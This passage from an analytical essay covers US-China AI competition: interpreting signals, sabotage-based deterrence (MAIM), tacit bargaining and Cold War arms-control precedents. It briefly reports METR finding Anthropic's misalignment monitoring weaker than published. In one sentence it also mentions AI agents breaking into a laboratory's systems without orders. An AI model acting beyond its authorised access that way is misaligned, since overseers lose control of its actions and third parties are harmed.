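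The gap remained in November, when Trump again opposed global regulation at Shenzhen but the Chinese foreign ministry said he had called for cooperation on "super intelligence," according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Each government can choose which parts of a private conversation to publish, so the ministry's account is better evidence of what Beijing wanted to emphasize than of what Trump was prepared to do.

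### Reading what Washington and its companies withhold

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Beijing might suspect that American agencies were using the early access to look for new cyber weapons, but Washington could also be protecting company secrets or hiding how little testing took place. The refusal is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Washington could narrow the possibilities by publishing the purpose and rules of the tests while keeping the results secret.

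Redactions in company reports are similarly ambiguous, unless an outsider has seen the missing material. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

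Foreign readers could learn much more from METR's comment than from the redactions. Suppose a Chinese analyst thought there was a 40 percent chance that the missing evidence was worse than the published evidence, and expected a company to withhold it 90 percent of the time if it was worse and 70 percent if it was not. The redactions alone would raise the analyst's estimate to only 46 percent. METR said directly whether the missing evidence was worse, without publishing the examples. This is close to what Carnegie and Carson want from an international organization, though here the company chose to give the evaluator access.

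The analyst should still hesitate to draw conclusions about the American government. Weak monitoring at Anthropic would be a reason to fear an accident, but it would not show that the government wanted to take the risk, or even knew about it.

### Reading Chinese officials and experts

American analysts can learn about Chinese fears of AI from what Chinese officials tell each other. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and called for early warning and emergency response systems. China's national emergency plan, revised that year, also covers AI safety. These sources deserve more weight than a speech at an international conference because Chinese officials are supposed to act on them, so misstating the government's priorities would confuse its own administration.

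Translation can create a false impression of agreement. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," and officials also use it for political control of online content. An American who reads every mention of AI *anquan* as fear of losing control of AI will overestimate how much the two governments have in common.

Expert writing is a weaker guide to policy. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing red lines, is far better connected than most academics, but she no longer speaks for the government. Her signature shows that Beijing tolerates the view that AI needs firm limits, but not that Xi shares it.

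Analysts tend to find what they expect. Someone who already thinks China wants dominance can dismiss its warnings about AI as propaganda, while someone who hopes for cooperation can collect many reassuring quotations. Analysts can partly guard against this by comparing what Beijing publishes in English for foreigners with what it tells local officials in Chinese. If only the English version mentions losing control of AI, Beijing may be saying what it thinks Americans want to hear.

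## Whether threats of sabotage can restrain rivals without an agreement

A government that cannot tell what its rival wants may try to restrain the rival with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for the resulting condition, in which each state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage such a bid.

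*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become the "default regime" whether or not anyone advises it. Its reasoning is that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent superiority, or risk losing control of a system that could threaten everyone. The article also recommends that states accept this mutual vulnerability and make it stable. Someone could believe the prediction and still think the result would be a disaster.

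Hendrycks and Khoja list the measures that would make MAIM more stable. States would:

- set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that a rival knows what to expect
- tie their threats to concrete national security interests
- hold multilateral talks to clarify and update red lines
- avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation
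- introduce transparency and verification, including AI-assisted inspections of data centers

Hendrycks and Khoja say minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A state can spy on a rival and threaten it without the rival's consent, but it needs that consent to send inspectors. They hope MAIM would hold off a destabilizing race for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

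### How likely is it that rivals would act this way?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tries to estimate how likely the prediction is to be true in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He assumes that the United States leads and that China would do the sabotaging, though the roles could be reversed. He gives a probability for each of three premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold.

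| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| China sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. The best reason to expect Chinese leaders to fear this is that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The best reason to doubt it is that even a superintelligent system might fail to disable China's entire nuclear arsenal, and dozens of warheads could survive.

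This premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and the evidence is mixed. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a government can fear for its infrastructure without expecting to lose its place in the world. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney's figure of seventy percent would be high for Chinese opinion now, but it is a forecast of opinion after several more years of progress.

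If Chinese leaders did expect to lose their power, they would have a strong reason to act, because no American promise could reliably bind a United States that had become unbeatable. But they would also fear escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and Washington might see damage to its data centers as an attack on its economy and armed forces. Stealing an American model might be a less dangerous way to keep up, and Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025) that China could very likely do so if it wanted to. Delaney added in a later essay that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

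The United States would have good reason to back down, since its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But giving in to sabotage would look weak, and hawks in Washington could win the argument. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences.

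Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't need independence if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. The multiplication is unsound if the two 60 percent figures are instead separate impressions of how China and the United States tend to behave. Delaney accepts that the two countries' behavior is connected, since China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce response.

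The next table shows how much the connection could matter. It keeps the 70 percent chance that China is afraid in the first place, the 60 percent overall chance that it acts, and the 60 percent overall chance that the United States is the kind of country that would back down.

| How China decides | China acts, US backs down | China acts, US fights on |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to American resolve | 25% | 17% |
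| Opportunistically: 80% likely to act if the US would back down, 30% if not | 34% | 8% |
| Desperately: 40% likely to act if the US would back down, 90% if not | 17% | 25% |

An opportunistic China judges American resolve well and attacks mainly when it expects to succeed. A wider conflict is much more likely with a desperate China, which attacks mainly when a determined American government has ignored its warnings. Delaney's figure of 25 percent could therefore be too low or too high, and China's motive affects the danger of a wider conflict even more than it affects the chance of success.

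Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, though, successful Chinese sabotage is enough to cause that delay, and the probability of that is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the sabotage works and the United States also gives way. Both figures leave out the result that supporters of deterrence want most, in which the United States expects sabotage and so never races, leaving China nothing to attack.

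### Can sabotage do enough damage?

A threat deters only if the rival believes it and has more to lose than to gain by ignoring it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists four conditions for the threat itself: the threatening state can carry it out, it is willing to do so despite the consequences for itself, the damage would outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival weighs potential losses against gains. David Abecassis wrote the critique, which MIRI published in a series that represents the views of individual authors, not the whole organization.

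Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a rival down. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model and continue. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides have continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

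Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation are also skeptical. They objected in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI is unusually exposed to sabotage. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centers, laboratories and chip supply would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

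These positions differ less than they seem to, because a delay might be enough. MAIM is meant to prevent one country from dominating the others, and a leader loses its advantage if the delay is as long as its lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. But if the two countries sabotage each other equally, as in the tabletop games, the gap stays the same. If China damaged American projects while expanding its own, Washington would see this as a bid for dominance, and Delaney thinks it would probably escalate.

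### Would the threat outweigh the prize?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues raise a different problem. A state loses its AI program whether it halts the program to avoid sabotage or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. For example, suppose a program costs 5 and will win a prize worth 100 unless sabotage stops it. If the alternative is to give up and get nothing, the state will go ahead unless sabotage is more than 95 percent likely to work.

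Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as intelligence recursion, would encourage the rival to choose safer ones. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample evidence that it was hostile.

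The first of these points partly answers the RAND objection, because the rival would have something to keep. If a slower program that nobody would sabotage is worth 60, the rival will choose it once sabotage of the faster one is more than 35 percent likely to work. So a narrow threat may deter better than a demand to stop all advanced AI. But this advantage shrinks as the value of winning rises. If winning is worth 1,000, sabotage must again be about 94 percent likely to work. Abecassis expects stakes that high, since each government may believe it is choosing between lasting security and subjugation.

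He concludes that states would have to go beyond *deterrence by denial*, or convincing a rival that its project will fail. They would need *deterrence by punishment*, or threatening enough harm elsewhere that even a successful project would not be worth having. Punishment is usually more likely to escalate, and the threat is harder to believe because the state making it must accept more danger to itself.

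### Who deters the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney think that the leading country could deter sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Launching missiles at data centers would be even more dangerous, and most governments regard training AI as a normal activity.

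Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. The idea of keeping the peace through the threat of mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They respond to the RAND charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive" by arguing that a bid for total dominance is too, and that resisting such a bid is self-defense.

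If hints of nuclear retaliation can protect the American power grid from cyberattack, they can probably protect American data centers too. China would then find it hard to restrain the United States by threatening sabotage, and deterrence would favor whichever country made the more frightening nuclear threats.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also a source of confusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the Cold War logic as a formula. A surprise nuclear attack has a fixed cost *I* and a probability *π* of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it works, the attacker wins a prize, and if it fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

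[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, an attack that is 90 percent likely to work is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12. If the attack is only 10 percent likely to work, the prize must be worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make war unattractive. In this model, the loser of a race to AGI cannot strike back, because the winner dominates it in every domain.

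Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such objections by arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The sabotage would come before the rival finished its project, much as the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear program to keep it from getting a bomb. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

Mazarr argues that MAIM is dangerous because it relies on striking first. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain from a first strike, and that kept both cautious. Under MAIM, each would have to stay ready to strike first on uncertain evidence, knowing that the other was doing the same. A state close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, because finishing before an attack came might let it block the attack.

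Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would create these dangers in any race to superintelligence, and that agreed escalation ladders and red lines would reduce them. They are partly right, since a frightened government could attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But a standing policy of sabotage would add to the danger, because armed forces would seek secret access to the other side's systems in peacetime, and some of those preparations would be discovered.

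The two governments might not weigh these risks carefully. Abecassis thinks ordinary caution could help, because leaders dislike risking a huge investment even when the odds favor them. But a crisis or fear of falling behind could make them reckless. Governments may also hesitate to restrain the private companies that do most of the AI work, for fear of losing their own chance to win.

### The circularity objection

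Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections, so they need not rely on espionage alone. MIRI objects that this is circular. If Washington cannot see whether a Chinese project has crossed a red line, it does not know when to carry out its threat. Beijing then has less reason to fear the threat or to admit the inspectors who would let Washington see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise warns that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

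Abecassis sees one solution, which is for a state to threaten assets it can already find, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects governments to resist it as blackmail. He would also want close scrutiny of any inspections obtained this way.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that deterrence can start with the intelligence that states already have and develop into a system of verification. They add that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one.

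Imperfect intelligence could get inspections started, but there would first be a period in which most attacks would hit harmless sites. If a closed Chinese facility had a 10 percent chance of housing a bid for dominance, and American intelligence raised an alarm at 80 percent of dangerous facilities and 20 percent of harmless ones, an alarm would mean about a 31 percent chance of danger. Washington would probably be wrong to attack, but Beijing could not be sure that it would hold back, so Beijing might let inspectors in to protect a harmless site. If inspections reduced false alarms to 2 percent of harmless facilities, an alarm would mean an 82 percent chance of danger.

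A government could also threaten sabotage if a rival refuses inspections, since it can observe a refusal directly. The United States did something similar with Iraq in November 2002, when Saddam Hussein let United Nations weapons inspectors return under threat of invasion. The United States gained this access without knowing what weapons Iraq had. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that opening their data centers would not protect them from a government that had already decided to attack. They could also refuse more safely than Iraq could, because they have nuclear weapons.

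### Sabotage as a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja think a limited attack could show a rival where the red line is if talks fail to do so. Delaney expects China to begin with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a full-scale war. Such acts would also be more convincing than another final warning, because a government that cared little about American AI would not risk retaliation over it. Even Abecassis thinks a gradual approach might help a state show its determination.

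One obstacle is that sabotage can serve as a warning only if the target knows who is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can tell who did it. That may be true of an attack meant only to make a project fail, but Washington could not learn from an anonymous breakdown that it had crossed a Chinese red line. It might take the breakdown for an accident or blame Russia. China would have to claim responsibility, at least privately, and so give up the protection of secrecy.

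Conversely, if AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate warning.

Even when a state knows who sabotaged it, it may mistake a warning about AI for the start of a war, because a country about to attack might also begin by disabling its enemy's computers. Suppose Washington sees a 5 percent chance that China is about to attack Taiwan. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such an attack would start with sabotage of American data centers, and a 5 percent chance of similar sabotage as a warning about AI if no attack is coming. If the sabotage happens, Washington should raise its estimate of the chance of war from 5 percent to 39 percent. During a crisis, when its estimate was already 30 percent, it should raise it to 84 percent.

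An explanation would help a great deal. If China would privately explain 80 percent of genuine warnings, but would send the same explanation as a trick before only 10 percent of wars, a message received in calm times would lower Washington's estimate of the chance of war from 39 percent to about 7. But China would be more tempted to use the trick if it worked. Delaney also observes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting had broken out over Taiwan. China may therefore be most willing to send such a warning when Washington is most likely to misread it.

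American bombing of North Vietnam is a discouraging precedent for gradual escalation. From 1965, President Lyndon Johnson increased the bombing in stages, partly to show Hanoi that continuing to support the war in the South would bring increasing damage. Hanoi kept sending troops and used the time to build up its air defenses. A country that suffered mild sabotage as a warning could likewise disperse and fortify its data centers, which would make further sabotage harder.

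### No government has embraced the idea

Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. The official language about the two governments' September dialogue contains no red line.

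Either country may still have plans for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. But while a secret plan can damage a rival's project, it can't deter a rival who doesn't know about the threat.

RAND researchers have since focused on making AI systems harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up with the other's progress, and disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims for the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

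This advice conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable. Delaney notes that anyone who favors MAIM might put data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the strictest cybersecurity. But weak security would also help criminals and terrorists steal advanced models, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent dangerous AI from spreading.

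Whether states should fortify their data centers depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total power. There would then be no obvious time to attack, and fortified data centers would make both sides feel safer. But if recursive self-improvement could produce an overwhelming lead within months, fortification might remove the last means of stopping it. The doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is a sharp acceleration, but it is far too small to show that such a lead is possible.

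Mazarr admits that a promise not to attack would not remove these fears, because there is too little trust. People also disagree about which outcome to fear most. Delaney argues that someone who thinks AI cannot be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of conflict to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war would not. In either case, he recommends research into verification, because it would give governments a way to enforce a pause or a limit if they later agreed on one.

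## Restraint by mutual example, and the nuclear record

A state that threatens sabotage tries to stop its rival by making it less attractive to go ahead. A state could instead hold back first and see whether its rival follows. George Downs and David Rocke call this *tacit bargaining*, which *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines as an attempt to influence another state's policy through behavior instead of diplomatic exchanges. They count it as bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome depends on both sides choosing to cooperate. If it succeeds, the two states have a tacit agreement.

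Schelling (2005) pointed out in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, that the United States and the Soviet Union were already doing much of this. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of lines that the Soviets could presumably recognize. Neither country jammed the other's military communications or assassinated its leaders. Schelling also thought both might hold back from using nuclear weapons in a limited war, even though both officially denied that such a limit was possible.

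Like Lamberth and Scharre, Schelling thought that both tacit and signed agreements last mainly because each side expects that if it stops cooperating, the other will too. They do not depend on trust. He suspected that two enemies would understand each other better if they admitted that they distrusted each other completely.

Tacit bargaining needs a simple limit, for the same reason that "no gas" is a better focal point than "some gas". Schelling expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a selective one, in which each side picked its own permitted sizes and altitudes. A simple limit may favor one side, but he thought a state could accept this more easily if circumstances, rather than its rival, had dictated the limit.

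The rival also has to understand what the restraint is for. A treaty can specify what each side must do even if their motives stay unclear, but in informal bargaining, Schelling wrote, "the spirit bears most of the burden". His example was an American shift toward missile submarines, which can survive a surprise attack, so their commanders are under less pressure to fire early. Washington might intend the shift as an invitation to build safer forces, while Moscow might see only more submarines. Likewise, if Washington asked a company to delay an AI model that was good at hacking, Beijing might think the release was simply late.

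Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026) reproduces advice from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling advises a government to explain itself to an audience it takes seriously, let its rival overhear, and listen to the rival in turn. When Soviet authors learned how closely Western analysts had read their book on military strategy, they corrected some of the text for a second edition and seem to have softened its more extreme claims. By Schelling's reasoning, Beijing might learn more from what American officials tell Congress about a limit on AI than from a message addressed to Beijing.

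Schelling thought an offer of restraint could include a threat. In 1912 Germany was planning to build more battleships. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, wanted Germany to know that Britain would keep to its own program if Germany kept to its original one, but would otherwise build two ships for each extra German one. Germany expanded its fleet anyway, but Schelling judged that Britain had lost nothing by trying.

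### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned restraint by example into a program. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his argument to members of Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope. The great powers were used to answering each other's moves, so a government that matched a rival's new missile might also match a concession.

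Osgood called his program Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). A government announces that it intends to reduce tension, takes a small step and invites the rival to respond however it chooses. If the rival does, the next step is larger. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), add that the steps should cover different fields and places and continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing.

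Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compare GRIT with two other ways of starting.

| Strategy | Opening move | If the rival does nothing | Who chooses the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | A step, with an open invitation to respond | Take more steps for a while | The rival |
| Tit-for-tat | A step, with no explicit invitation | Wait | The rival |
| Conditional reciprocity | An offer to act if the rival does something specific | Do not act | The state making the offer |

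GRIT suits rivals that deeply distrust each other, because a suspicious government will probably dismiss the first concession as a trick. But it is riskier for the state that starts. An offer of conditional reciprocity carries no risk if the rival refuses, so it is weaker evidence of good faith. Bunn and Holloway add that the three approaches are less separate from diplomacy than they look, because in most cases where one side's restraint led to cooperation, the two governments had talked beforehand.

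### How one misread move starts a feud

Tit-for-tat means showing restraint in the first round and then copying whatever the rival seemed to do in the previous round. Suppose Washington and Beijing both follow it in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both race. In the second round, American analysts mistake a Chinese weather-forecasting data center for a secret AI project.

| Round | Washington | Beijing | Payoffs (Washington, Beijing) |
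|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | 4, 4 |
| 2 | Restrains | Restrains, but seems to race | 4, 4 |
| 3 | Races | Restrains | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Restrains | Races | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Races | Restrains | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Restrains | Races | 0, 5 |

The two governments now take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 4. Each believes it is only responding to the other. A second mistake could end the retaliation or set both racing at once. If mistakes keep happening, even very rarely, the two will spend only about a quarter of the rounds in mutual restraint in the long run, and average 2.75.

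A more forgiving rule ends the feud. Suppose each government lets one apparent violation in three pass. Washington then has a one-in-three chance of not retaliating in round 3. If it does retaliate, Beijing has the same chance of not retaliating in round 4, and so on. On average, there will be two acts of retaliation before one government lets an apparent violation pass and mutual restraint returns.

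Forgiveness makes cheating more attractive, but in this example a cheat would still lose by it. A state that raced in every round against this rule would average 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Cheating would be worthwhile only if the rival forgave more than two violations in three. But the safe amount of forgiveness shrinks as the gain from racing alone grows. If racing alone were worth 7, forgiving more than one violation in four would make cheating worthwhile. If it were worth more than 8, a state could race once, accept its punishment in the next round and still come out ahead, so even a rival that always retaliated in kind could not deter it. A government that thinks one successful sprint could win the whole AI race is in that position.

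In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod examined generosity, which is the rule above, and contrition as responses to mistakes in carrying out a move. A contrite state that has raced by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without answering it. That would end the feud in the table by round 5. But Washington would first have to discover its mistake about the data center, which is harder than noticing that one's own officials have disobeyed an order. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models (*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, 2025), misperceptions that both sides know about eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. It would therefore help if Washington told Beijing what it thought it had seen before acting on it.

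Consistent bias is a harder problem than random mistakes. Governments tend to overvalue their own concessions and undervalue their rival's. Suppose each side sees only 80 percent of any cut the other makes and matches what it sees. If one side cuts 100 weapons, the other cuts 80, and the cuts that follow are 64, 51 and 41. Each side thinks the other is cutting too little. Downs and Rocke built such a bias into simulated arms races. They write that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would have been historically naive. If they are right, real governments are close to the point where tacit bargaining stops working.

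*Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All four affect AI. A government can hide a project, fail to detect another state's, mistake a company's decision for national policy, or fail to control a company or its AI agents.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

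On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries completed their own tests first. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviets also stopped. The Soviets carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

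With no inspectors, each side relied on its own seismometers and air samples, which could miss a small underground explosion. Schelling guessed in 1960 that everyone had probably kept to the moratorium, except perhaps for the tests easiest to disguise. The American laboratory at Los Alamos did run secret experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT, which Washington did not regard as tests. Meanwhile, American scientists worked out that a country could muffle a much larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Schelling thought negotiators should always expect someone to find a new way to evade detection.

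The commitment first weakened in December 1959, when Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out dozens of explosions that fall, including the largest in history, so it must have been preparing for months while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks and atmospheric testing the following April.

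No state in the nuclear testing moratorium had agreed to stop preparing for new tests. An AI moratorium that covered only training runs would have the same weakness, because a government could stockpile chips and build data centers during the pause, then resume training well ahead of a rival that had not done the same. The testing moratorium did not lead directly to a treaty, but three years of talks in Geneva gave the negotiators a good idea of what each side would accept.

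### Kennedy's pledge and the Limited Test Ban, 1963

On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and the Soviets also stopped testing in the atmosphere. Ending bomber production was a small concession, because Moscow was already shifting to missiles. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline that month. Other countries could easily detect a violation of the testing halt, because an atmospheric explosion scatters radioactive debris that they can collect outside the tester's borders.

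On August 5 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain turned this pledge into the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

Historians of the idea disagree about whether this was an application of Osgood's program. Matthew Bunn's Belfer Center article reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The treaty was also nearly ready, since Washington and London had proposed a ban in August 1962 with the same exception for underground tests. Kennedy's pledge probably helped Khrushchev accept an existing offer, which is a more modest achievement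 than breaking a deadlock.

The wider thaw did not last. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, wrote that by autumn West Germany and other allies were objecting and an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to propose steps of their own, so Washington would have had to keep responding to moves it had not chosen. Some restraint survived, and in April 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each announced, without a treaty, that they would cut production of material for nuclear weapons.

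Gorbachev was less successful with a similar initiative, although he followed almost all of Osgood's rules. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. The two superpowers and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

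The convention had no inspectors, and Moscow broke it on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

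Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had just hidden their program better. That may have been a convenient excuse, but Downs and Rocke's biased observers would reach the same conclusion, because the Soviets could not see whether Nixon had ended the program. The United States did not resume it, and lost little by giving it up, because American leaders thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary.

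### Observing SALT II without ratifying it, 1979 to 1986

The United States and the Soviet Union never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), but both observed its limits as a political commitment. President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles that carry several warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the vote never took place.

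Both governments nevertheless said they would do nothing to undercut the agreement if the other did the same. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as "fatally flawed", but as president he kept to it. In 1985 he decided to dismantle an old missile submarine so a new one would not take the United States over a treaty limit. The two sides checked each other with satellites and other remote sensors, but they argued over what they saw. Washington accused Moscow of encoding too much of the data from its missile tests and of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25. Moscow said the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile.

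In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer be bound by SALT II, and in November the United States exceeded one of its limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The agreement would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so the United States had voluntarily kept to the limits for longer than the treaty would have required. START followed in 1991, using some of SALT II's counting rules and making deeper cuts.

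### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 to 1992

The largest case began after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, when American officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do something similar, and Gorbachev announced comparable measures eight days later. Bush and Yeltsin both announced further reductions in January 1992.

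A handful of people drafted Bush's initiative in three weeks. The American weapons to be destroyed included about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. Lubianetsky (2024), in *New Nuclear Age, New Nuclear Problems*, puts the total number of weapons withdrawn from service at about 17,000. Most were Soviet, which is why Washington was so eager for a reply.

Neither side had a right to inspect the other. Americans could see some of the weapons leave Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics, but could not count what Russia destroyed. The United States later accused Russia of not completing its promised reductions, and decades afterward Western analysts still estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. No treaty on these weapons has followed. The initiatives removed the weapons that had worried both governments most, which also removed much of the pressure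 to negotiate.

### The anti-satellite test pledge, 2022
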